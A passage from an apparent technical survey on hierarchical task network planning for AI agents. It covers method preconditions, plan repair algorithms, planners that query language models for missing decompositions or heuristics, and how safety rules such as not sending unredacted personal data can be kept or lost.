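| Method preconditions, HDDL reading | 30 | 15 |
| Method preconditions, first-action reading | 19 | 5 |
| Load and dispatch each require an open bay | 15 | 0 |
| Bay open at load and until dispatch | 10 | 0 |
| Load, dispatch, label, close, reopen in that order | 1 | 0 |

For this rule, the best choice is to put the condition on load and dispatch themselves. This rejects every unsafe plan and no safe one, and it works in any standard planner. The condition then applies wherever a method uses the action, which is an advantage for a general rule but not for one that depends on why the action is used. In Ondrčková and Barták's example, hazardous packages require a safety team at pick-up and drop-off. Ordinary packages use the same pick-up action but need no team. A developer could create a separate action for hazardous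 packages, but would then have to ensure that no method uses the ordinary action for them.

Under the first-action reading, a compound task can do this without a second action. The task "Pick up hazardous package" would have one method, with the safety team as its precondition and the ordinary pick-up as its only subtask. The precondition then has to hold immediately before the pick-up. A compound task for dispatch, with an open bay as its precondition, would work the same way. Under HDDL's reading, these compound tasks don't guarantee that the precondition holds immediately before the action with partial order, because the check may still run too early.

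Some rules concern what happens between two actions. For example, a package may have to stay on the truck from pick-up to drop-off. If drop-off only requires the package to be on the truck, another task could unload it on the way and load it again. A between constraint rules this out. In the loading-bay example, a between constraint also rejects five plans in which the bay closes and reopens between load and dispatch, although no goods move during the closure. This is too strict if the bay only has to be open at the moments of loading and dispatching.

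Under total order, Ondrčková and Barták can convert a between constraint into before constraints on the subtasks that follow. This doesn't work under partial order, because an action from another task can come between any two subtasks. A developer can instead write a lock by hand. Before load, the robot reserves the bay, which it can do only while the bay is open, and after dispatch it releases the bay. The close action requires that nobody has reserved the bay. This lock allows the same ten orders as the between constraint and uses only features that HDDL already has. But every action that can close the bay needs the same condition, and the lock fails if a developer forgets to add it to even one of them. Nau and colleagues used flags of this kind in the 2002 planning competition because they found them more convenient than SHOP2's built-in protected conditions.

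Total order makes the two readings of a method precondition identical, because no action from another task can come between the check and the method's first action. It also prevents other tasks from interfering later in the method, but the method can still break its own condition. A method that requires "clean" and then runs collect and send will send personal data however the surrounding tasks are ordered. Total order also rules out useful plans in which tasks overlap. SHOP2 has a more limited option, a keyword that makes one subtask immediately follow another.

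*A Semantics for HTN Methods* (Goldman, 2009) shows how to look for conditions that need protection. One example is a method that moves a vehicle to a target and photographs the target. The method always works for one target, but with two, the vehicle may drive towards one, turn back towards the other, and repeat this many times. Goldman exposed the problem by letting a program insert extra movements between the method's steps. This test can find every problem that interleaving causes, but it may also report some that no actual combination of methods would produce. In the loading-bay example, inserting close between load and dispatch would reveal the fault that the first-action reading misses.

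### Changes from outside the plan

All these remedies restrict what the planner may put into a plan, so they can't prevent changes by people or programs that the hierarchy doesn't include. Goldman distinguishes protections, which stop the planner from adding interfering actions, from monitors, which detect outside events during execution. In his example, a rover clears its solar array, drives to a rock and starts drilling, which requires a clear array. The plan is correct if only the rover acts, but not once the model includes dust storms, because a storm may cover the array during the drive. A monitor specifies which condition to watch during execution, but the program executing the plan must also be able to deal with the dust.

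The rover's own actions never put dust on the array, so a planner would not guard against it. Similarly, an agent's library may contain no action that adds personal data to a file after redaction, but a colleague with access to the file can still add some. The agent then needs to test again that the file contains no personal data just before sending it. A person's approval may likewise have to expire when the state it was based on changes.

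Even with a late test, conditions can change before the action if the two are separate steps. Goldman describes the same problem with protections. One method sets a sensor, a second method changes the setting, and only then does the planner try to protect the first setting. He solves this by adding the protection in the same step as the action that sets the sensor. For Report, the email tool could take a fixed copy of the file, test that copy for personal data and send the same copy. Later edits to the original would then not affect what the client receives.

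## Repairing a plan after something goes wrong

If a test just before sending shows that a file is no longer clean, the agent has to decide how to continue. It can stop, replan (discard the plan and make a new one from the current state), or repair the plan (change only the part it hasn't carried out yet). None of these options can undo an action that has already run. In classical planning, past actions matter only through their effect on the current state, but in HTN planning they may also have started a procedure that the agent still has to finish.

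### The unpaid toll

Höller, Bercher and colleagues, in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation*, give the example of a car crossing a toll zone. The methods add one payment for every road segment driven inside the zone, and the driver pays on leaving. The original plan has three segments and three payments. After the first segment, the driver learns that a road ahead is closed. A planner that starts again from the car's position returns three more segments and three payments, so the driver uses four segments and pays for three. The new plan omits the payment for the first segment because the state doesn't record that debt. Only the methods link segments to payments, and the new plan starts after the first segment.

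Höller and colleagues therefore define a repaired plan as one whose executed and new actions together form a plan that the methods can produce from the initial task. The new actions must also be executable in the state that actually occurred. In the toll example, this gives four payments. Alternatively, a developer could write the methods so that planning can start safely from any state, or the system that triggers replanning could add the missing tasks. Höller and colleagues prefer their definition because both alternatives require people to anticipate every situation in which a plan might fail.

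### Four classes of repair problem

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines three repair algorithms for totally ordered hierarchies: SHOPFixer, IPyHOPPER and Rewrite, its name for the approach of Höller and colleagues. The paper distinguishes four classes of repair problem.

| Class | What has happened | Algorithm that uses this definition |
|---|---|---|
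| 1. Normal execution | The observed state is the predicted one. | none, since no repair is needed |
| 2. Anomaly | The observed state differs from the predicted one. | Rewrite |
| 3. Predicted task failure | In addition, a remaining action will fail, or a method that starts with it will have a false precondition. | SHOPFixer |
| 4. Predicted action failure | In addition, the precondition of a remaining action itself will be false. | IPyHOPPER |

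The classes overlap, and every problem in class 4 is also in classes 2 and 3.

Rewrite turns the repair into a new planning problem:

1. It adds a counter and numbered copies of the executed actions, as in the translation for plan verification, so that every plan must begin with those actions in their actual order.
2. It adds the disturbance to the effects of the last executed action.
3. It lets the methods use either an original action or one of its numbered copies, and allows the originals only after the executed part.
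4. It gives the problem to an ordinary HTN planner. Whatever follows the executed actions in the resulting plan is the repair.

The new problem's size is at most quadratic in the combined size of the hierarchy and the executed actions. If the original was totally ordered, tail-recursive or acyclic, the new problem is too, so an algorithm can always decide whether a repair exists. No algorithm can decide this for every hierarchy, because finding a plan that starts with a given sequence is undecidable in general.

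SHOPFixer, which Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, built on a successor to SHOP2, aims to change as little of the plan as possible:

1. During planning, it records a causal link for each precondition, which connects the action that made a fact true to the action or method that needs it.
2. After a disturbance, it follows the links to the first remaining action or method that has lost a precondition. If there is none, execution continues.
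3. It freezes the executed actions and returns to the task whose decomposition introduced the failed step.
4. It decomposes that task again from the current state. If this fails, it goes back to earlier decisions.

With complicated preconditions, the links can cause false alarms. If a step needs "p or q" and both are true, SHOPFixer may record a link only for p, then treat the step as broken when p becomes false, even if q is still true. This adds work but doesn't make SHOPFixer miss a failure.

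IPyHOPPER handles methods and actions written as ordinary Python functions, which have no explicit preconditions from which to build causal links. Zaidins, Roberts and Nau, in *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair*, use simulation instead:

1. Remove the decomposition of the failed action's parent task.
2. Look for a new decomposition from the current state, moving up the tree if none works.
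3. Simulate the rest of the plan.
4. If a later action fails in the simulation, repair the plan there in the same way, and continue until the simulation reaches the end or no options remain.

In tests on three domains with an error rate of 10%, the algorithm used 34% to 41% less processor time than its predecessor, which discards everything planned after the failed action.

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can restart a failed task. If a task consists of actions a, b, c, and c becomes impossible after b, they may switch to another method and produce a, b, a′, b′, c′. Rewrite rejects this sequence unless the methods can produce all five actions. Goldman and colleagues accept that Rewrite's stricter definition is arguably more correct, but object that it rules out repairs most people would consider reasonable.

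Unlike the other two algorithms, Rewrite may assign the executed actions to a different method. Suppose collect has run as part of the method with-redaction, the redaction tool breaks, and another method for Report consists of collect, summarise and send. Rewrite can treat the finished collect as the first step of that method and continue with summarise. The other two algorithms would collect again, and would find no repair if the agent had only single-use access to the data. Because Rewrite can change the method, an approval for the original method may not cover the repaired plan.

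Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can find every repair that SHOPFixer can. A third method, Rewrite, finds some repairs that neither of them can and misses some that both can.

### When the redaction comes undone

Suppose an agent has run collect and redact, and a check has confirmed that the file holds no personal data. A synchronisation program then restores an older version of the file. The predicted state was {file}, but the actual state is {file, personal}. The task report has only one method, with-redaction, so the only action left is send.

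What happens next depends on where the developer has put the rule against sending personal data. The rule might exist only in a separate specification, or it might be a precondition of a method or of the action itself. In the method version, the compound task Send has a single method, which requires "personal" to be absent and contains only the action send. The table shows which actions each algorithm would still run.

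| Where the rule is | Class | Rewrite | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specification | 2 | send | send | send |
| Precondition of the method for Send | 3 | no repair | collect, redact, send | send |
| Precondition of the action send | 4 | no repair | collect, redact, send | collect, redact, send |

With a separate specification, SHOPFixer, IPyHOPPER and Rewrite all let the agent leak the data. Send requires only that the file exists, and it still does, so SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER find nothing to repair. Rewrite makes a new plan, but after collect and redact, send is the only way to complete Report.

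If the condition is written as a method precondition, SHOPFixer detects that the method for Send no longer applies. But IPyHOPPER tests only the preconditions of actions in the parts of the plan it keeps, so its simulation succeeds and the agent sends the personal data.

When the rule is part of the action itself, nothing leaks. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER restart Report, so the complete sequence is collect, redact, collect, redact, send. This sequence is safe, but a plan verifier would reject it because no single Report produces it. Rewrite finds no repair. The hierarchy doesn't allow even the obvious one, adding a second redact before sending, which would give collect, redact, redact, send.

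(One clause in the formal definition of classes 3 and 4 would rule out these restarts, because it replans only the unexecuted subtasks of a partly executed task. For Report that would leave only send. The table follows the pseudocode and the worked examples in the paper, which start the whole task again.)

A developer can write methods that allow for recovery. For example, the compound task Clean could decompose into either redact alone or redact followed by Clean. The method with-redaction would then consist of collect, Clean, send. With these methods, Rewrite can add a second redact and stay within the hierarchy. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER would still collect the data again, because Clean has already finished and they can only reopen tasks above the failed action in the hierarchy.

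### Repairs solved in three domains

The 2025 comparison used three domains from planning competitions. In Satellite, satellites photograph targets and may lose power, pointing or calibration. In Rovers, vehicles collect samples and images and may lose data or their line of sight. In Openstacks, a factory fills orders and may lose products or fail to ship them. Zaidins and colleagues ran each problem 50 times, with one random disturbance and a limit of 300 seconds. They wrote their own version of Rewrite because no runnable one was available.

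| Domain | Runs | SHOPFixer solved | IPyHOPPER solved | Rewrite solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60–85%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 973 | 925 | 902 |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,455 | 1,500 |

(The text of the paper gives somewhat higher failure counts for Rovers than the paper's own table, which is the source of the figures here.)

In most of its failures, Rewrite proved that no repair exists under its definition, and it very rarely timed out. In one Satellite case, which closely resembles the undone redaction, an instrument loses its calibration after the satellite has calibrated it and turned to the target. The methods never allow two calibrations without an observation between them, so Rewrite finds no repair, while the other two algorithms calibrate again. In Openstacks, Zaidins and colleagues had to add a "reset" action to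 make recovery possible, and with it Rewrite solved every run.

IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on Satellite and Rovers, though its times varied more than SHOPFixer's. SHOPFixer handled large problems better, and all 45 of IPyHOPPER's failures on Openstacks were timeouts. Rewrite was usually the slowest because it derives the whole plan again, including the part that has already run. Zaidins and colleagues warn against concluding much from Rewrite's slowness, since its designers had not tried to make it efficient.

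The domains were not designed for repair, and the disturbances were chosen to leave most problems solvable, so the success rates don't indicate how often an office agent could recover. None of the runs tested a safety rule separate from the preconditions.

### Changing a plan at a user's request

A plan may also need to change because a user dislikes it. In *Change the Plan*, Behnke, Höller and colleagues (2016) determined how hard it is to make the changes a user requests if the hierarchy must still allow the resulting plan.

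| Request | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Put one task before another and change nothing else | NP-complete |
| Put one task before another, reordering the rest if necessary | NP-complete |
| Add, remove or replace one action | NP-complete |
| Stop relying on a particular effect of an action | NP-complete |
| Put one task before another with at most k changes to the plan | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Find any plan with two given actions in a given order | undecidable |
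| Find any plan that contains, or avoids, given actions | undecidable |

The undecidable requests are still semi-decidable. Adding, removing or replacing an action takes polynomial time in classical planning, but in hierarchical planning a program must also verify the changed plan. The first request is hard instead because a solution needs only one executable linearisation, which the new ordering may exclude. This request would take polynomial time if every linearisation had to be executable. The bound for k changes depends on k being very large, and Behnke and colleagues suggest that a limit of about ten changes may be manageable in practice.

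A change to a plan can meet the user's request and follow the task hierarchy but still be unsafe. For example, if the library contains the method `direct`, which allows `collect` to be followed by `send`, a user who asks to remove `redact` gets a plan that sends the collected material unredacted.

Behnke and colleagues treat requests as direct edits to a plan. People can also state requests in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes whole sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (2009) uses a variant of LTL to express preferences about plans and about how tasks are decomposed. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) tested with 24 participants whether people can give a planner such formulas at run time without changing its domain model. For Report, "no sending until redaction" is written ¬send U redact, and the safety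 rule is □(send → ¬personal), where □ means "always".

### When a repair stays safe

A safety property concerns an entire execution, so a checker has to evaluate it over the executed actions and the new ones together. Suppose Report ends with a fourth action, archive, and the client must not receive more than one copy. If archive fails after the agent has sent the report, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER may restart the task and plan collect, redact, send and archive again. The executed actions and the new plan each include one send, but together they send the report twice.

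A checker can avoid replaying the whole history by using an automaton for the rule, as in the check on Reports. Let q be the automaton's state after everything that has happened so far, and s the observed state of the world. A repair is safe exactly when the automaton, started in q, never reaches "broken" as the new actions run from s. If q is already "broken", no repair is safe. In the example, q records one earlier send, so a second send leads to "broken".

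A repaired plan can conform to the hierarchy and still be unsafe. If the library contains only with-redaction, every plan for Report is safe. But when the synchronisation program restores the old file, Rewrite accepts a sequence from this library that leaks the data. The proof that the library is safe didn't cover this case, because it calculated each state from the effects of the agent's actions, and the restored file was not one of those effects.

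Conformance preserves a rule that mentions only actions if every sequence the methods can produce obeys it. This condition must hold even for sequences that normally cannot be executed, because a disturbance may make them possible. Every repair by Rewrite then obeys the rule, because the whole sequence still comes from the methods. Rewrite therefore preserves the toll rule, and also the limit of one copy if every method for Report contains a single send. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER do not guarantee this, because restarting a task can produce sequences outside the hierarchy.

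However, rules that cover only actions can miss the danger. After the file is restored, the sequence collect, redact, send still satisfies ¬send U redact, which requires only that nothing be sent before redaction. The formula □(send → ¬personal) forbids sending whenever personal data is present, so it catches the violation if the checker uses the observed state.

If the precondition of send includes this rule and the email tool tests the file it sends, no repair by any of the three algorithms can break the rule, whatever the methods contain. Developers can also test a library against disturbances they expect by adding an action such as "restore old version", letting it occur between any two steps, and rerunning the check on the whole library. With-redaction fails this test if send requires only the file. The result covers only the disturbances developers added and repairs that stay within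 the hierarchy.

Between repairs, a checker needs to keep several things.

| Information | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The state of each rule's automaton | Accounts for everything executed so far |
| The latest observed state | Gives the starting point for the new actions |
| The executed actions in order | Allows a test of whether the whole sequence fits the hierarchy |
| The decomposition tree, with abandoned attempts marked | Shows which approved methods the repair has replaced |
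| The number of repairs so far | Prevents an endless cycle of failure and retry |

The automaton's state can include markers that describe the past, such as "ever-leaked", which an agent can't recover by inspecting the file. If a repair program builds its starting state only from new observations, it loses these markers, and a past violation looks as if it never happened.

### Repair in language model agents

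Recent agent systems repair parts of plans in ways that resemble the HTN algorithms, although most have no fixed library of methods. *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses almost the same problem as the undone redaction, but for robots. Its system records separately whether an action has finished and whether its effect still holds. If a robot has placed a support for a bridge and something later moves it, the placement is still marked as finished, but the system also records that the support needed for the next step is no longer in place.

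LOGIV plans in PDDL, the standard language of classical planning, and uses a vision-language model to extract facts from camera images. To repair a plan, it chooses which unfinished actions to keep and works backwards from the goal to find what must be true before they start. A planner then searches for actions that make this true, and a separate program validates the new and retained actions together. For Report, this procedure would keep send, find that it needs a clean file, and insert redact. The second redaction is allowed because there is no hierarchy to forbid it. If the system can't establish a necessary fact within the allowed number of observations, it stops.

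On 20 simulated tasks without added disturbances, LOGIV raised mean success from 71.67% to 82.33% on one benchmark and from 42.33% to 57.67% on another. On real robots, successes rose from 12 to 17 in 30 trials, but that is too few trials to be sure how large the gain is. Removing the dependency checks reduced success under disturbances from 60% to 48%. Replanning all remaining actions instead of repairing locally raised the number of needlessly repeated actions from 0.2 to 1.6. Validation starts from the current state and does not replay finished actions, so enforcing a rule such as "send only one copy" would require a separate fact in the state.

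*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) has a language model split a household task into two to five subgoals and write a block of steps for each. If a step fails, the model rewrites only the rest of that block. In tests with one injected failure per task, SAGE and the methods that rewrite the whole remaining plan all recovered every time, but SAGE needed 1.18 model calls per recovery, while the others needed 2.87 to 3.71.

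Two details of SAGE's repair algorithm would matter for safety. It checks the preconditions of the rewritten steps but appends the later blocks unchanged, so a repair that breaks a later step may go unnoticed until a run-time check reaches that step. It also calculates the state at the point of failure by simulating the completed actions. For Report, simulating collect and redact would give a clean file even after the synchronisation program had restored the personal data.

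Other systems limit repairs in similar ways. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) traces a failed step back to its ancestor in the decomposition and repairs only the affected part, keeping that part's inputs and outputs the same. Keeping these fixed doesn't restrict side effects inside the repaired part. The planner in *Beyond Entangled Planning* receives only the active subtask's history and the results of its prerequisites, so a separate component would have to enforce any rule that depends on the full history.

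The repair prompt in *GraSP* (2026) gives the model five options: change a step's parameters, insert a missing prerequisite, substitute another approach, reorder steps, or skip a step whose goal is already achieved. For Report, the right repair would be to insert the redact step. If the model skipped that step because an earlier observation showed a clean file, the plan would leak the data.

A model may also drop necessary steps when it rewrites a plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more subgoals after replanning, but their new plans matched human plans less well. For plans written in PDDL, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The experiment did not measure safety, but an agent can omit a step such as redaction and still deliver the report.

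If no repair exists within the hierarchy, people can change the hierarchy. In *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, Lutalo and Bercher start from a plan that should be allowed and use a language model to help repair methods that are missing actions. Given the plan collect, redact, redact, send, such a program could add the missing second redact to a method. That would change what every later Report may do, so the library would need a new safety check before any agent used it.

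## Planners that ask a language model for missing decompositions

When a hierarchy has no method that works, a planner can query a language model for a decomposition during planning. *ChatHTN* describes a planner of the same name that does this with ChatGPT, and proves that the planner is sound even though the model's answers are often wrong. The strength of this guarantee depends on the effects that people have declared for each compound task.

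### From a missing method to a plan

ChatHTN works through a totally ordered list of tasks from left to right, as SHOP does. It keeps track of the simulated state, the remaining tasks and the actions chosen so far. Its next step depends on the first task in the list:

1. If the task is an action and its precondition holds, the planner adds it to the plan and computes the next state. If the precondition is false, this branch of the search fails.
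2. If the task is compound, the planner tries each applicable method in turn and backtracks if its subtasks lead nowhere.
3. If no method leads to a plan, the planner queries the model, puts the answer in place of the task and continues. If that fails too, so does the branch.

ChatHTN queries the model with two prompts. The first contains the available actions as Python functions, the task with its declared preconditions and effects, and the current state, and asks for a step-by-step list of subtasks. The second returns this list to the model and asks it to match each subtask to one of the given actions, with no explanation. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, who built ChatHTN, got better results from two short prompts than from one with all the requirements. Because the model's answers could send the planner into endless loops, ChatHTN also records each pair of state and task and abandons a branch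 when a pair recurs.

The planner reaches step 3 when no method applies or when every applicable method has failed. Suppose Report has only the method with-redaction, and the redaction tool is unavailable. An ordinary HTN planner finds no plan, which is what the company would want. ChatHTN asks the model for another way to produce the report, and the answer may be the sequence collect, send, which has no redaction step.

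Any executable sequence of actions that achieves a task's declared effects can become part of a plan, even if nobody wrote a method for it, so a safety check on the method library doesn't cover every plan. A developer could instead check whether any executable sequence of actions breaks the safety rule, or list the tasks for which the planner must not query the model.

### What a verifier task proves

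ChatHTN inserts a verifier task after the subtasks of every decomposition. The verifier is an action with no effects, and its precondition is the compound task's declared effects. If a model's plan for moving a package leaves out the unloading, the package is still in the truck at the end, so the verifier can't run and the planner backtracks.

Handwritten methods have verifiers too. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that handwritten methods that always produced correct plans by themselves could produce incorrect ones when the model supplied other parts of the plan. A likely reason is that a method can depend on a condition that always holds after the other handwritten methods run, such as a truck being at the right depot.

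The planner can get past a verifier only in a state where the declared effects hold, and it returns a plan only when no tasks remain. By then it must have passed every verifier, and the precondition of every action must have held. The plan is therefore executable in the model of the world, and each compound task's declared effects hold when that task ends. This soundness argument holds even if the language model is unreliable, provided that the actions' descriptions are correct. It doesn't cover what happens in the middle of a task, what else the task changes, or whether a later task undoes its effects.

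If the Report task declares only the effect "sent" and the model returns the steps "collect" and then "send", ChatHTN accepts the plan because the verifier requires only that effect. The next table shows three ways to tighten this requirement. One uses the permanent marker "ever-leaked". In this example, sending any personal data sets that marker.

| Requirement | collect, redact, send | collect, send | collect, send, redact |
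|---|---|---|---|
| Declared effect: sent | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Declared effects: sent, not personal | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Declared effects: sent, not ever-leaked | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Declared effect: sent; the action send requires not personal | accepted | rejected | rejected |

The marker catches a plan that redacts the file only after sending it, which a requirement that the file be clean at the end would miss. The condition on send is simpler and also covers any send outside a compound task. With either one, the planner rejects the plan before any action runs, so only a query is wasted. A developer could also check the inferred effects of the model's answer, as with any other method that a model writes.

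### Tests with missing methods

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN in three domains: package delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue. For each domain they wrote one problem whose solution needs every compound task, then removed parts of the problem or the library. They used gpt-4-turbo, whose answers varied from run to run even at a temperature of zero, and allowed up to five attempts per test.

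| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A plan in all three domains, without any queries |
| One condition removed, so that no solution exists | No plan in any domain, after three or four queries |
| One method removed, or all methods for one task | A plan in every test, on the first attempt in all but five |

The top-level delivery task was the hardest case. ChatHTN needed all five attempts when one of that task's two methods was removed. Removing some of the other methods made no difference because they covered only special cases, such as a task whose effects already hold. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also describe a test with no methods for any task, but don't list its results separately.

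These tests are small demonstrations of soundness. Soundness follows from the algorithm, so the three unsolvable problems could have exposed only a programming error. One problem per domain is too few to show how often a model's decomposition is wrong, and none of the tests included a safety rule beyond the declared effects.

### Keeping the model's answers as methods

ChatHTN discards each decomposition after using it, so five similar tasks may need five queries. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) turns the answers into reusable methods. Once a decomposition passes the verifier, the program replaces the names in it with variables, so a way to rescue Maria from one location becomes a way to rescue anyone from anywhere. The program then computes the new method's precondition by goal regression, which starts with the declared effects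 and works backwards through the actions. At each action, it removes the facts that the action makes true and adds the facts that the action requires. The remaining facts must hold before the first action.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested this with gpt-4-turbo on ten random problems in each of two domains. Delivery problems had five packages and plans of just over 50 to nearly 80 actions. Rescue problems had five survivors and plans of 21 to 47 actions. They removed one method at a time, ran each problem three times and deleted the learned methods after each problem. Learning consistently reduced the number of queries, and the planner solved at least as many problems as it did without learning. It sometimes solved more, because fewer queries meant fewer chances of a wrong answer. When the top-level method was missing, the planner rarely succeeded with or without learning, because the model had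 to plan the entire problem at once.

Goal regression keeps only the conditions that the declared effects and the actions need. Suppose a redacted file already exists when the agent starts Report, so the state is {file}. A single send is enough, so the model answers with that. Starting from "sent", regression removes "sent" and adds "file", which send requires. The learned method is therefore "if a file exists, send it". This is the method resend, which made a library unsafe when combined with prefetch. In the state {file, personal}, the method still applies, its verifier still passes, and the agent leaks the data. The first use was safe because the file contained no personal data, but no declared effect or action precondition includes that condition, so the method doesn't either. If send requires the absence of "personal", regression copies that condition into every method that ends in send.

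A learned method can also fail when two variables stand for the same object. Suppose the model moves a file by copying x to y and then deleting x, and the declared effect is that y exists. Regression gives the precondition that x exists. If a later task uses the same name for x and y, the precondition holds, but the plan deletes the only copy. Xu and Muñoz-Avila's printed regression formula doesn't rule out this case, because it uses what actions require and make true but not what they make false. The verifier catches the failure because ChatHTN tests the declared effects again every time it uses a method. This makes reusing a method as safe as using it the first time for anything in the declared effects, but it doesn't protect anything else.

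The extension also gives every task a method that does nothing if the task's declared effects already hold. For Report, the effect would have to specify which report. Otherwise the planner could skip this month's report because the client has already received last month's.

The learned methods contain only fixed sequences of actions, so a method learned from a location with two survivors doesn't work for three. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, October 2026) removed this restriction by allowing compound tasks in the model's answers. It also had the planner learn in advance from small problems. The model solves a random problem and marks which actions belong to which task, a program checks the solution, and the planner learns the lowest-level tasks first. The training problems had 32 to 54 facts, and the largest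 test problems had 2,082.

Without this preparation, the planner failed on medium and large problems in two of the four domains because it exceeded the limit of 30 queries. The model's decompositions were sometimes "locally valid but globally flawed", meaning that they passed their own verifier but left the world in a state that made a later task impossible. The planner then had to backtrack one step at a time, making new queries along the way. These mistakes only cause a planner to use more queries and computation, but an agent that acts on each decomposition as soon as its verifier passes would discover the mistake only after carrying it out.

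### Models that only guide the search

A language model can help an HTN planner without proposing decompositions. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026), the model writes only a heuristic, a function that estimates how many more actions are needed to complete the remaining tasks. The planner uses these estimates to decide which partial plan to develop next.

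For each domain, Meneguzzi and colleagues gave the model the domain file, the smallest and largest problems, and a working heuristic from another domain, and the model returned a Python class. They generated several candidates per model, ran them on the smallest problem and kept the one that needed the least search. They tested nine models on 180 problems from seven totally ordered domains, with 30 minutes per problem.

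| Planner | Heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pytrich | Counts facts and tasks that every plan must include | 130 |
| Pytrich | Adds up the cheapest decomposition of each task | 132 |
| Pytrich | Written by a model, with model and search algorithm fixed in advance | 143 |
| PANDA | Its best standard heuristic | 153 |
| Pytrich | Written by a model, with the best choice for each problem | 155 |

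The last row is an upper bound because the model is picked after the results are known. Even the fixed configuration benefits somewhat from hindsight, since it uses the best of the chosen model's candidates on each problem.

Of the 928 generated heuristics, 563 passed a basic check of the interface and 482 solved at least one problem. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no working heuristic for five of the six domains on which they were tried. A bad heuristic can't make an accepted plan invalid, because it affects only the order in which the planner considers partial plans. The planner creates those partial plans only by applying methods and executable actions, and it accepts a plan when no tasks remain. Pytrich also never discards a partial plan because of the heuristic's estimate, so a bad heuristic can use up the time limit but can't rule out a solution.

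This holds only if the heuristic does nothing except return a number. In Pytrich, the heuristic is ordinary Python code that receives the planner's data structures, so faulty or malicious code could alter them. Checking the resulting plan with a separate verifier would remove this dependence.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) goes further for classical planning, with a planner and heuristics written in Lean and a Lean-checked proof that every plan the search returns is valid. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the heuristics for 13 domains, along with proofs that they never overestimate the remaining cost, which ensures that the plans are as short as possible. Validity doesn't depend on these proofs. The planner solved 281 competition problems and 67 new ones, compared with 221 and 51 for Scorpion, a leading conventional planner.

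A valid plan may still be unsafe, and the heuristic can influence which valid plan the planner finds. If Report has both its original methods, a heuristic that counts remaining actions gives 2 for direct and 3 for with-redaction, so the planner would try direct, the unsafe method, first. The heuristic can't add plans to the hierarchy, so if a check has shown that every plan in the library is safe, that result applies with any heuristic. The result doesn't extend to ChatHTN, because each query can add a decomposition that the check didn't cover.

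### How well current models plan unaided

ChatHTN assumes that language models can't reliably produce or verify plans, and cites evaluations from 2024. The strongest models have since improved greatly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems from eight classical planning domains and checked every plan with a validator. The second column below is for versions of the problems in which random strings replace all meaningful names.

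| Planner or model | Solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the models' valid plans had several hundred actions, and one had 1,729. The models needed far more computing power than the conventional planners, which run on a single processor core.

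In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a planning program for each of 13 domains, along with a proof that the program solves every problem satisfying given constraints. Lean verified the proofs for 12 domains. People had to write the constraints, but each verified proof covers every starting state they permit, whereas ChatHTN learns a method from one state and tests it again at each use.

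These results weaken the practical reason for asking a model only for small pieces of a plan. A check is still needed, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. The validator also tests only whether a plan can be executed and reaches its goal, so if the goal were "sent", it would count the plan "collect, send" as a success.

Smaller models have improved less evenly. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Models that were larger or reasoned for longer were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly better at judging which states are reachable.

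A planner also needs to recognise when no plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) deliberately used older models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they recognised an unsolvable problem in only 32 of 360 attempts. On solvable problems, the best combination of model and prompt succeeded 77.5% of the time when it wrote the whole plan first, but no agent that chose actions one by one exceeded 40%. Most of these agents' failures came from actions whose preconditions were false. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that a sound validator should intercept such actions before they run, and that the model should not be left to decide when to check.

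None of the newer tests required a decomposition tree. *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) did require one, but tested only Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a model from 2024. On 614 HTN problems, the model produced 25 correct plans and no correct decompositions. Current models would probably do much better, but their results in classical planning don't show how often they can supply a correct tree along with the plan.

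## Turning a written plan into one that can be checked

ChatHTN makes the model choose from formal actions, but most agents write their plans in prose. A person or program has to translate such a plan before any HTN check can run on it. If the translation is wrong, the checker may prove the safety of a plan that the agent never proposed.

### What a prose plan leaves out

Suppose an agent writes, "For the client report, collect this month's data, then redact it and send it to the client." A checker needs six things from this sentence.

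| To recover | Wording | What the translator must add |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "collect", "redact", "send" | Which tool each verb stands for |
| Parent-child links | "For the client report" | That the three steps form one method for Report |
| Order | "then", "and" | Whether redact must come before send |
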